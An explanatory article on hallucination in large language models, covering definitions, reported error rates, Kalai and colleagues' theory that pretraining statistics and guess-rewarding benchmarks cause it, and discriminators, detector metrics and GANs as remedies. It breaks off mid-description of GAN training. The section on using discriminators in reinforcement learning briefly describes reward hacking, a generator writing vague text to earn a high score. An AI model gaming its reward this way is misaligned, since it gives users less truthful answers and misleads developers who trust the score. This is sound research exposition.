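# Hallucination in large language models and the use of discriminators to reduce it

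## What counts as a hallucinated answer and what a discriminator does

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on very large amounts of earlier writing. Much of its output is correct, but some is fluent, specific and wrong, which is usually called "hallucination". Researchers have tried many ways to reduce hallucination. One family of methods adds a second trained model, called a discriminator, that scores text as acceptable or not.

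In a small test in May 2025, described in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The chatbots made up all three titles, and Kalai finished the dissertation in 2001. None of the models searched the web before answering.

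Any of these titles could belong to a real computer science dissertation, so the error is hard to see. A reader who asked only one chatbot would have no reason to doubt its answer, but asking all three would show that they disagree. Some detection methods use this kind of disagreement. The same authors also asked another DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave dates in July, June and January, but the birthday is in autumn.

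### Agreement with a source and agreement with the world

The dissertation titles are errors of factuality, which means agreement with the world. Many uses of language models also involve a second standard, faithfulness, which means agreement with a given source. For example, a chatbot's summary of a contract should agree with that contract, whatever may be true elsewhere.

An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a user supplies a one-sentence document, "The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1889", and asks for one fact from it about the tower's origins. Four possible answers fare as follows.

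| Answer | Compared with the document | Compared with the world | Verdict if only falsehoods count | Verdict if the document must support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1889." | Supported | True | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "It opened in 1899." | Contradicted | False | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "Gustave Eiffel's company built it." | Neither supported nor contradicted | True | Acceptable | Hallucination |
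| "I don't know." | No claim about the tower | No claim about the tower | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The third answer is true, and a general reader might be glad to have it. But it would mislead someone who relies on the summary to reflect the document, which matters a good deal in a medical record or a court file. Conversely, if a misprint in the document gave the year as 1899, the second answer would be faithful but false.

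"I don't know" is an abstention. Kalai and colleagues count abstentions as valid outputs because they contain no falsehood. In this example the abstention is still useless, because the document contains an answer. A model that abstained from every question would never hallucinate, so a low hallucination rate means little unless we also know what share of questions the model answered.

Researchers often divide hallucinations further into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but they define these terms differently. In work on automatic summarising, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor rules out. The sentence about Eiffel's company is extrinsic in that sense, although it is true. For Kalai and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are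 in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the prompt contains the word and the correct answer is one. An extrinsic hallucination, in their usage, contradicts the training data or external reality. By these definitions, the invented dissertation titles are extrinsic, and the true sentence about Eiffel's company is neither kind.

A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" may include true statements in one publication and exclude them in another, so the two rates are not comparable even if the models and questions are the same. Kalai and colleagues mention another common definition, which covers any output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, a model that guessed Kalai's birthday correctly would still have hallucinated.

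A working definition that covers both main uses of the term is that a hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported by the material it should be based on. "Plausible" excludes gibberish, which readers can reject themselves. The "unsupported" criterion applies only when there is such material, for instance a document to summarise.

Some writers object to the word "hallucination". In medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model has no perceptions. They think "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented detail without intending to deceive, fits better. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject both words, along with "bullshitting", a philosopher's term for talk that is indifferent to truth. They explain the mistakes by how chatbots detect probabilistic patterns in training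 data. Their objection has some force, since all three terms come from descriptions of human minds, but nearly all the technical work uses "hallucination".

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually at random but in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole passage of n tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

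P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × … × P(wₙ given w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Given the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in", a model might assign a probability of 0.90 to "1889", 0.04 to "1887" and smaller amounts to other years (the figures are invented for illustration). It would then write the right year nine times out of ten. For a famous building, the training text contains the fact thousands of times, so most of the probability goes to one answer. The title of one computer scientist's dissertation may appear in the training text once or not at all. The text does contain many other dissertation titles, so the model spreads the probability over words typical of such titles. Picking one likely word after another produces a plausible title, but no step in the procedure checks it against a library catalogue.

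This picture is simplified, because writing one word at a time does not fully explain hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time. They trace hallucination to the statistics of fitting a model to language and to tests that reward guessing.

Developers can supply some of the missing facts through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches documents relevant to the question and the language model receives them together with the question. The "search the web" function of many chatbots works this way. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, credits retrieval and chatbot companies' internal filters with improving accuracy, but finds that hallucinations persist because the model still writes its answer from learned word patterns. It can also misread the documents or add claims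 that they don't contain.

### How often it happens

Published hallucination rates range from a few per cent to more than half. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the testers asked for and what they counted as a failure.

When the user supplies no document, an answer is judged against facts about the world. Eickhoff (2026), in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, describes a study by seven researchers of chatbots' answers to health questions. The failures included unfounded claims and footnotes that led nowhere. Eickhoff also faults the chatbots for not challenging misguided questions, such as which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer. An answer to that question can do harm without inventing any facts, so "wrong" covers more in this setting than "hallucinated".

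Chatbots still make errors when they have access to the web. *AI and Hallucinations*, from heise online, reports that in a 2025 test of Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, about 37 per cent of answers contained errors, compared with around half in an earlier test. Many of the sources the chatbots gave were invented, so readers could not use them to check the answers. Gemini did surprisingly badly, although it can use Google's live search and database of facts. The percentage counts faulty answers, which may contain several errors or only a slight one.

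When testers give a model a document, they judge its answer by how faithful it is to that document, and the number of hallucinations they count depends on how strictly they read. Vectara, a startup founded by former Google employees, had chatbots summarise news articles and looked for information that the articles did not contain. The New York Times' *Chatbots may 'hallucinate' more often than many realise* reported in 2023 that the chatbots invented information at least 3 per cent of the time and as much as 27 per cent. Uwe Peters of Utrecht University and Benjamin Chin-Yee of Western University and Cambridge looked for subtler errors in almost 5,000 summaries of abstracts and articles from scientific journals, written by ten leading models, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and LLaMA. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports inaccurate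 conclusions in as many as 73 per cent of cases.

The 27 and 73 per cent figures measure different errors, so the gap between them does not mean that models became worse at summarising. Vectara counted invented information, while Peters and Chin-Yee looked at exaggeration, as when a finding about one group of patients becomes a claim about patients in general. A summary can exaggerate in this way without inventing a name or number, so a checker that looks only for invented names and numbers would pass it. The 73 per cent is also an upper limit across the cases Peters and Chin-Yee studied, not an average.

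All of these figures apply only to the model versions that the researchers tested. Companies replace their models every few months, so a rate from 2023 or 2025 cannot be used as the rate for a model released in late 2026.

### Why readers do not catch the errors

Experiments suggest that users may not catch a chatbot's false answers. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that answered correctly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. The ratings don't show whether users missed the errors or noticed some and forgave them because they liked the style. Either way, a company that tunes its chatbot to please users could not tell from such ratings that the answers were false.

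*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes related work in the United States by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State, who found that a conversational manner makes people more likely to trust misinformation. People are ordinarily wary of machines because they assume machines lack human intuition and judgement. The more personable the chatbot was, the less wary people were, even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Sundar attributes this to replies feeling custom-made for the user's question. The study also included a website for verifying answers, and the researchers found that such tools can make users more sceptical.

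Someone still has to choose to use such a tool. A discriminator is appealing because it can examine every answer, including those nobody would have thought to doubt.

### What a discriminator is

A discriminator separates correct statements from incorrect ones, roughly as a spam filter separates spam from other email. Its developers collect examples and label the correct ones positive and the incorrect ones negative. During training, the discriminator gives each example a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts the discriminator's internal numbers so that positive examples score higher and negative ones lower. Afterwards it can score new text, and its users choose a threshold below which they treat a text as suspect. Many discriminators are language models retrained to output a score instead of prose. The model whose text a discriminator judges is called the generator,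 and a discriminator used to find hallucinations is often called a detector.

What a discriminator can learn depends on the examples its developers show it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with toy examples. The positive ones include "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday". The negative ones include a greeting full of spelling mistakes, a claim that "SPELL" has three Ls, and a wrong birthday for an invented person named Colin Merivale. Spelling follows patterns, so a discriminator that has seen enough well-spelled text can recognise a misspelling it has never seen. Counting letters follows a rule, though an unsuitable type of model may fail to capture it. Birthdays follow no pattern, so seeing a thousand people's birthdays does not help a discriminator judge the next person's.

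Most of the hallucinations that worry people involve arbitrary facts, such as names, dates, titles and case numbers, where a false answer looks the same as a true one. A discriminator that receives only the sentence about Kalai's dissertation can judge whether the title sounds like a dissertation title, and all three invented titles do. If it also receives the library record, it can compare the two texts, which is far easier. A discriminator that receives a reference document along with the claim is called a checker. Someone must first find the right document, and the checker cannot detect errors in the document itself.

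Developers can use reference material, meaning text taken as correct, to make the discriminator's training examples, or they can show it to the discriminator when it judges an answer. In the first case, the discriminator has to rely on knowledge stored in its parameters, which has gaps for rare facts.

### Where it can act

A discriminator can intervene while the generator is writing. At each step the generator proposes several next words, the discriminator scores the text as it would stand with each of them, and the program picks a word by combining the two sets of scores. Given the document about the Eiffel Tower, the discriminator would give "1899" a low score before the program picked a word, so the error would never be written. This method takes a lot of computation because the discriminator must run many times for a single answer. The discriminator must also judge unfinished sentences,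 which is difficult because a fragment such as "The Eiffel Tower opened in" is neither true nor false.

Waiting for the complete answer is simpler. The discriminator then scores the whole text or each claim in it, and the system may show a warning, pass the answer to a human colleague, have the generator try again, or block the text. A step that removes or blocks text because of a score is a filter. Researchers at the University of Groningen worked on a system of this type for the customer support desk of AFAS, a Dutch software company. A second AI system uses the company's internal documentation to judge whether the chatbot's answers are correct. The system could save up to 15,000 working hours a year on simple yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions, according to University of Groningen's *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers*. This projection of staff time doesn't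 show how many wrong answers would still reach customers.

The third opportunity comes during the generator's training. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes many answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward comes from a discriminator, the generator should gradually learn to write text that the discriminator accepts. The finished chatbot then doesn't need a discriminator running alongside it. But this training rewards truth only as far as the discriminator's score reflects it, so the generator also adapts to the score's flaws. For example, if vague sentences score well because they contain little to contradict, the generator may write more of them. Earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

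These uses call for different evidence. A discriminator may sort a fixed set of test answers very well and still not help readers, because the system around it does nothing useful with its scores. To show that a discriminator helps readers, researchers have to compare the system's final output with and without it.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and that people who check them carefully find 100 hallucinations. The base rate, the share of outputs that are hallucinated before any automatic check, is 10 per cent. A detector examines the same answers, with these results:

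| | Flagged by the detector | Passed by the detector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations. If a detector flags 120 answers and 80 of them are hallucinations, its precision is 67 per cent. Recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags. If there were 100 hallucinations in total, its recall is 80 per cent. Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed hallucinations. Moving the threshold so that the detector flags more answers usually raises recall and lowers precision, because it catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct answers.

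F1 combines the two in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is about 73 per cent. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values, which guards against a detector scoring well by flagging everything. A detector that flagged all 1,000 answers would have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 10 per cent. The ordinary average of those figures is 55 per cent, while F1 is about 18 per cent.

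Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead in the other direction. The detector in the table has an accuracy of 94 per cent, but one that never flagged anything would reach 90 per cent on the same answers and catch no hallucinations.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate of hallucination, which is easy to overlook when a detector moves from the laboratory to everyday use. The detector in the table catches 80 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flags about 4.4 per cent of correct answers. If it performed at the same rates on 1,000 answers from a better chatbot, of which only 10 were hallucinated, it would catch 8 of them and raise about 44 false alarms. Precision would fall from 67 to roughly 15 per cent, so most of the flagged answers that staff reviewed would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers, as many have,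 the same detector would have a precision of about 95 per cent.

The table also shows how readers are affected if the detector blocks every answer it flags. Of the 880 answers that remain, 20 are hallucinated, so the rate among delivered answers drops from 10 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. Readers get no answer to the other 120 questions, including 40 that the chatbot had answered correctly.

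## Why language models state falsehoods

A filter that blocks suspect answers does not change the generator. How much a discriminator can help depends on why the generator makes errors, especially whether it lacks the information or fails to use it.

The most developed explanation comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, of OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. They posted it in September 2025 and published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They trace hallucination to two stages of a model's development. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text, creates the errors. Post-training, which turns the resulting "base model" into an assistant, should remove them, but developers choose between models by test scores that reward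 guessing.

### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with a classification task they call the "Is-It-Valid" problem. A classifier receives a series of statements and has to decide whether each one is valid. Half of the statements are plausible but false, picked at random with equal probability. The other half come from the same source as the training text, which the researchers assume to be free of errors. This assumption is unrealistic, but it lets them show that hallucination would occur even without bad data.

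Any language model can serve as such a classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. If |E| is the number of plausible false statements, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. A model that knows the facts gives true statements high probabilities, so the rule works well. If the rule works badly, the model must also write errors, at a rate of at least

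err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- err is the share of the model's own outputs that are false, in other words the base rate of hallucination.
- err_iiv is the share of statements in the Is-It-Valid problem that the model misjudges when used as a classifier.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, including "I don't know", and |E| is the number of plausible false ones. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so |V|/|E| is small.
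- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often those same texts occur in the source of the training data.

The proof splits all texts by whether the model generates them with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Above this threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the false statements it accepts. Each of these has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the Is-It-Valid problem, because false statements make up half of the problem and are all equally likely. The model generates each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high.

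Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true statements it rejects. Suppose these make up 10 per cent of the training source, and hence 5 per cent of the Is-It-Valid problem. If δ is zero, 10 per cent of the model's output also falls below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest is false. Adding the parts from above and below the threshold gives the bound.

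One person's birthday illustrates these terms. The possible answers are 365 dates and "I don't know". The correct date and "I don't know" are valid, and the other 364 answers are false, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27 per cent. The example assumes that writers who mention this birthday always give the right date.

| Model | Share misjudged (err_iiv) | Miscalibration (δ) | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
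|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 50% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0% | Below zero | 0% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | Below zero | 0% |

The model in the top row gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the right one, which makes up half of the classification problem. The model in the bottom row has no more information about the date, but it never states a falsehood. The bound allows this because its δ is large, since the model always outputs a sentence that never occurs in the training source. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) run similar checks on a perfect model and on one that always abstains in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT.

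Pretraining tends to make δ small. It penalises a model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. If a model generated its high-probability texts more often than they occur, scaling all their probabilities down a little would lower the penalty, so training would not yet have minimised it. Kalai and colleagues prove that δ equals the rate at which the penalty changes under this rescaling. They compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster whose average prediction of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Such a forecaster may still predict individual days poorly, and a model with a δ of zero may likewise have learned very little.

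### Facts that appear only once

For birthdays and other arbitrary facts, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" replaces err_iiv with the singleton rate (sr), which anyone who has the training text could calculate. It is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If 1,000 examples concern birthdays and 200 of them are about people who appear only once, the singleton rate is 20 per cent.

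This number also estimates how much the training text has missed. Alan Turing devised the method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. When a sample contains many one-off items, many others have probably escaped it. In the example, the chance that the next birthday to come up belongs to someone the model has never seen is also about 20 per cent. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this idea in 2024 to derive a bound for statements without prompts. The later version covers questions and allows abstention:

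err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 stands for the two valid answers to each question, the right one and "I don't know". The bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability.

For birthdays, 2/364 is about 0.5 per cent. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the result then depends on N:

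| Training examples about birthdays | Finite-sample term | Lower bound before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | Below zero |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as follows. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. This is a fair approximation for a very large training set, but the theorem guarantees a rate of only about 8 per cent for a million examples and about 18 per cent for a hundred million.

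The lower figure for a million examples comes from the method of proof, and does not mean that a smaller training set makes a better model. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* sets out the proof. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the finished model does not depend on the date, so one can treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Any classifier fixed before the draw will be wrong about that person half of the time on average, whatever rule it uses. Twice its misclassification rate is then at least about the share of questions about unseen people, which the singleton rate estimates. Both steps are approximations, and the finite-sample term allows for their error.

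The supplement also describes an algorithm that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every birthday in the training text. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the training source does for that question and otherwise picks a date at random. This algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and with a million examples its error rate is at most about 21 per cent. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve with that many examples is therefore between 8 and 21 per cent.

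Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem of hallucination, partly because the text reflects how often writers know an answer, not how often the model has learned it. If writers state a certain birthday nine times out of ten when the question comes up, a calibrated model must also give a date nine times out of ten, even if its training data did not include that birthday.

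Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation on simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Stopping at 50 per cent is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, which halved hallucination in some cases. These experiments support the mechanism, but they can't show how often a modern chatbot hallucinates. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) later used the same bound as background for a study of scientific discovery.

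This explanation does not fit one well-known kind of hallucination, the invented references that language models have often produced. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as an author's web page, a publisher's catalogue and other works' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. The mismatch does not contradict a lower bound, since a model may make more errors than the minimum, but something else must cause these errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

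### Other causes of error

A model that cannot represent a task well will perform it poorly, however much data it has seen. The letter-counting failure described earlier is an example. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps, uses the same information in the prompt to spell the word letter by letter and count one D.

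Kalai and colleagues also give an example based on many language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. Suppose such a model must add "her mind" or "his mind" to "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so the model predicts the same next words for both. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. More training text would not help, but a model that uses the whole sentence can complete both correctly.

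Errors in the training text are a more familiar cause. A model trained on pages that repeat a misconception may repeat it too. The bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes valid data. Post-training reduces some of these errors, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The September 2025 version of the paper lists two further causes. The first is unfamiliar prompts, which can mislead a model whose training text contained something similar but not the same. For example, a model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may give an answer that would suit a more common question. The second is computational hardness. Some questions have a definite answer that nobody can find in a reasonable time, such as the content of a well-encrypted message without the key, and the right response from a model of any size is "I don't know."

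### Why later training leaves errors in place

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, suggests that models often register that they lack an answer. In 2025, researchers found that one of Anthropic's Claude models declines to answer by default, and that internal signals for a familiar name switch this default off. They suspect that hallucinations often arise when those signals switch it off by mistake. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied unanswerable questions more generally, using ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It compared each model's scores, just before the first word of a reply, for the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin an abstention. The gap tended to be smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models did carry information about answerability, but the answer word still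 scored higher for 27 per cent of those questions. The study traced the decision to a small group of components, typically about 5 per cent of the total. Those that favour answering mostly act in the model's earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. The study does not cover wrong answers to questions that have an available answer.

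Post-training could in principle teach a model to make better use of such signals, but Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

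Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, with 20.6 per cent of its replies correct and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini was correct on 16.0 per cent and wrong on 20.8 per cent, and it abstained from the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8 per cent correct against 20.2 per cent, which shows that its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining.

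Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target, t, with each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t likely to be right. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model that is right with probability c, the expected score of answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the model's confidence, c, is greater than the target, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for a target of 0.75 (0.75/0.25), and 9 for a target of 0.9. The first version of the paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would make it worthwhile to answer at any confidence above 67 per cent. The Nature version has the correct figure.

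Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school examinations. A newer proposal is to state the penalty in the question, an approach called an "open rubric", so that a model can guess in a quiz but decline to answer when an error would be serious. Under this proposal, the best-known tests would also adopt such rubrics, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main rankings still reward guessing.

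In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check to see whether open rubrics would change which methods look attractive. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers in this table are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

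| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Average score when told that errors cost 1 point, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check greatly reduced errors in all four models. It also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalty stated, the check improved every score. Stating the penalty made the models more cautious, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the check, which is worse than abstaining from every question.

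The experiment changed the prompts and the scoring but not the models' training. It therefore shows that open rubrics would favour a method that reduces hallucination, but not that developers would adopt the rubrics or that models trained on them would guess less in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary tests have an advantage, because users rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow stated penalties and still guess when the prompt contains none.

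### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several publications argue that no improvement in training could eliminate hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarises the best-known argument, by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024). This argument treats truth as a function that gives one correct output for every input, and it counts any other output as a hallucination. For any list of models that a computer could generate one after another, one can construct a truth function on which every model fails, by making its output differ from the first model's on one question, from the second model's on another, and so on. All practical language models could appear on such a list.

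The theorem doesn't show how often a model fails, and the failure it guarantees may be on a question that no one would ask. It also counts "I don't know" as a failure, because that differs from the one correct output. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes failing to find the right output from hallucinating, which happens when the model answers anyway.

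Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their example is a program that has a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but by their own bound it must be badly calibrated, because it abstains far more often than the text a base model imitates. Their proof that hallucinations are unavoidable therefore covers only calibrated base models, and need not apply to the assistants that developers build from them.

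This reply refutes the strict claim that every language model must hallucinate, because one program that never states a falsehood is a sufficient counterexample, provided that abstentions do not count as errors. But the program is hardly a general assistant, and the example does not show how much a broadly useful model would have to leave unanswered. A model can abstain "when uncertain" only if it can recognise its own uncertainty, and models often fail to do so. Nguyen and colleagues' models leaned towards answering on 27 per cent of unanswerable questions.

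Current models differ widely in how often they abstain when they don't know the answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" if they did not know the name. The hallucination rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 92 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A model can therefore abstain on nearly all unknown names, at least when the prompt offers that option. A model that always answered "NA" would also score perfectly, so the result has to be read together with a model's performance on real species.

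*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an idealised generator that sees examples of an unknown language and has to produce new sentences in it. Earlier work required the generator to stop making errors eventually. If it may keep making them at a limited rate, it can handle collections of languages that it otherwise could not, and each increase in the permitted rate allows more. Some tasks in this setting are therefore possible only for a generator that continues to hallucinate. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable in an open world, where users can always ask about something new. The model can still abstain, but it has to detect that the question is new.

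Similar arguments apply to detection. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which presents its own impossibility theorem, describes an earlier proof that compares a model's detection of its own hallucinations with the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for all cases. Such results still apply when a discriminator is added, because a generator and a discriminator together are still a computer program. The proofs rule out a perfect detector for every possible input, but a detector could still catch most invented birthdays.

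### What a separate discriminator can still do

The bound applies to the classifier made by thresholding the generator's own probabilities. A separately trained discriminator may do better on tasks where the generator is a poor model, as DeepSeek-R1 does at counting letters. For arbitrary facts, a second model has no advantage if it was trained on the same text and receives only the claim. The proof for unseen birthdays also applies to it, because its output cannot depend on a birthday that was not in its training text.

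New information, such as an entry in a birth register, removes that obstacle. This information can also come from different training examples, such as answers that people have graded. However, a separate theorem limits what a detector can learn from true statements alone.

A discriminator can also make the system abstain, even if the discriminator cannot supply the right answer. Suppose that 20 per cent of questions concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text, that the generator answers all the others correctly, and that the training text contains no abstentions. A discriminator that identified the missing people could replace those answers with "I don't know". The error rate would fall to zero, and the system would still answer 80 per cent of the questions. This is consistent with the bound because the filtered system is no longer calibrated. Its δ has risen to 20 per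 cent, which cancels the singleton rate.

Discriminators are imperfect at recognising when a model should answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to make this decision from the components they had identified. It was right in 81.4 per cent of cases on average, compared with 69.2 per cent when they relied on the model's own preference. Unnecessary abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent of answerable questions. On two sets of questions that the network had not seen in training, the accuracy of the decisions improved by an average of 6.9 percentage points. These figures measure only the decision to answer, so giving the wrong date for someone whose birthday is on record would not count as a failure.

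## Discriminators from generative adversarial networks

A discriminator needs negative examples, and people usually have to judge many texts to supply them. A generative adversarial network avoids this work by treating everything the generator produces as a negative example. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and tested it on small images, such as handwritten digits and faces. Other researchers have since applied it to text, some to reduce factual errors.

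### The adversarial game

The generator, G, turns random numbers, z, into an output, G(z), such as an image. The discriminator, D, receives either a generated output or a real example, x, from the reference material, and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, since progress on either side forces the other to improve. The objective is

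min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real examples in the first term and over generated outputs in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator scores every real example 0.9 and every generated output 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator scores everything 0.5, V falls to 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39.

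Training alternates between the two models:

1. The program draws a batch of real examples and generates a batch of outputs.
2. It adjusts the discriminator so that the real examples score higher and the generated ones lower. It can repeat these two steps several times.
3. It generates a new batch and adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher, while the discriminator stays fixed.

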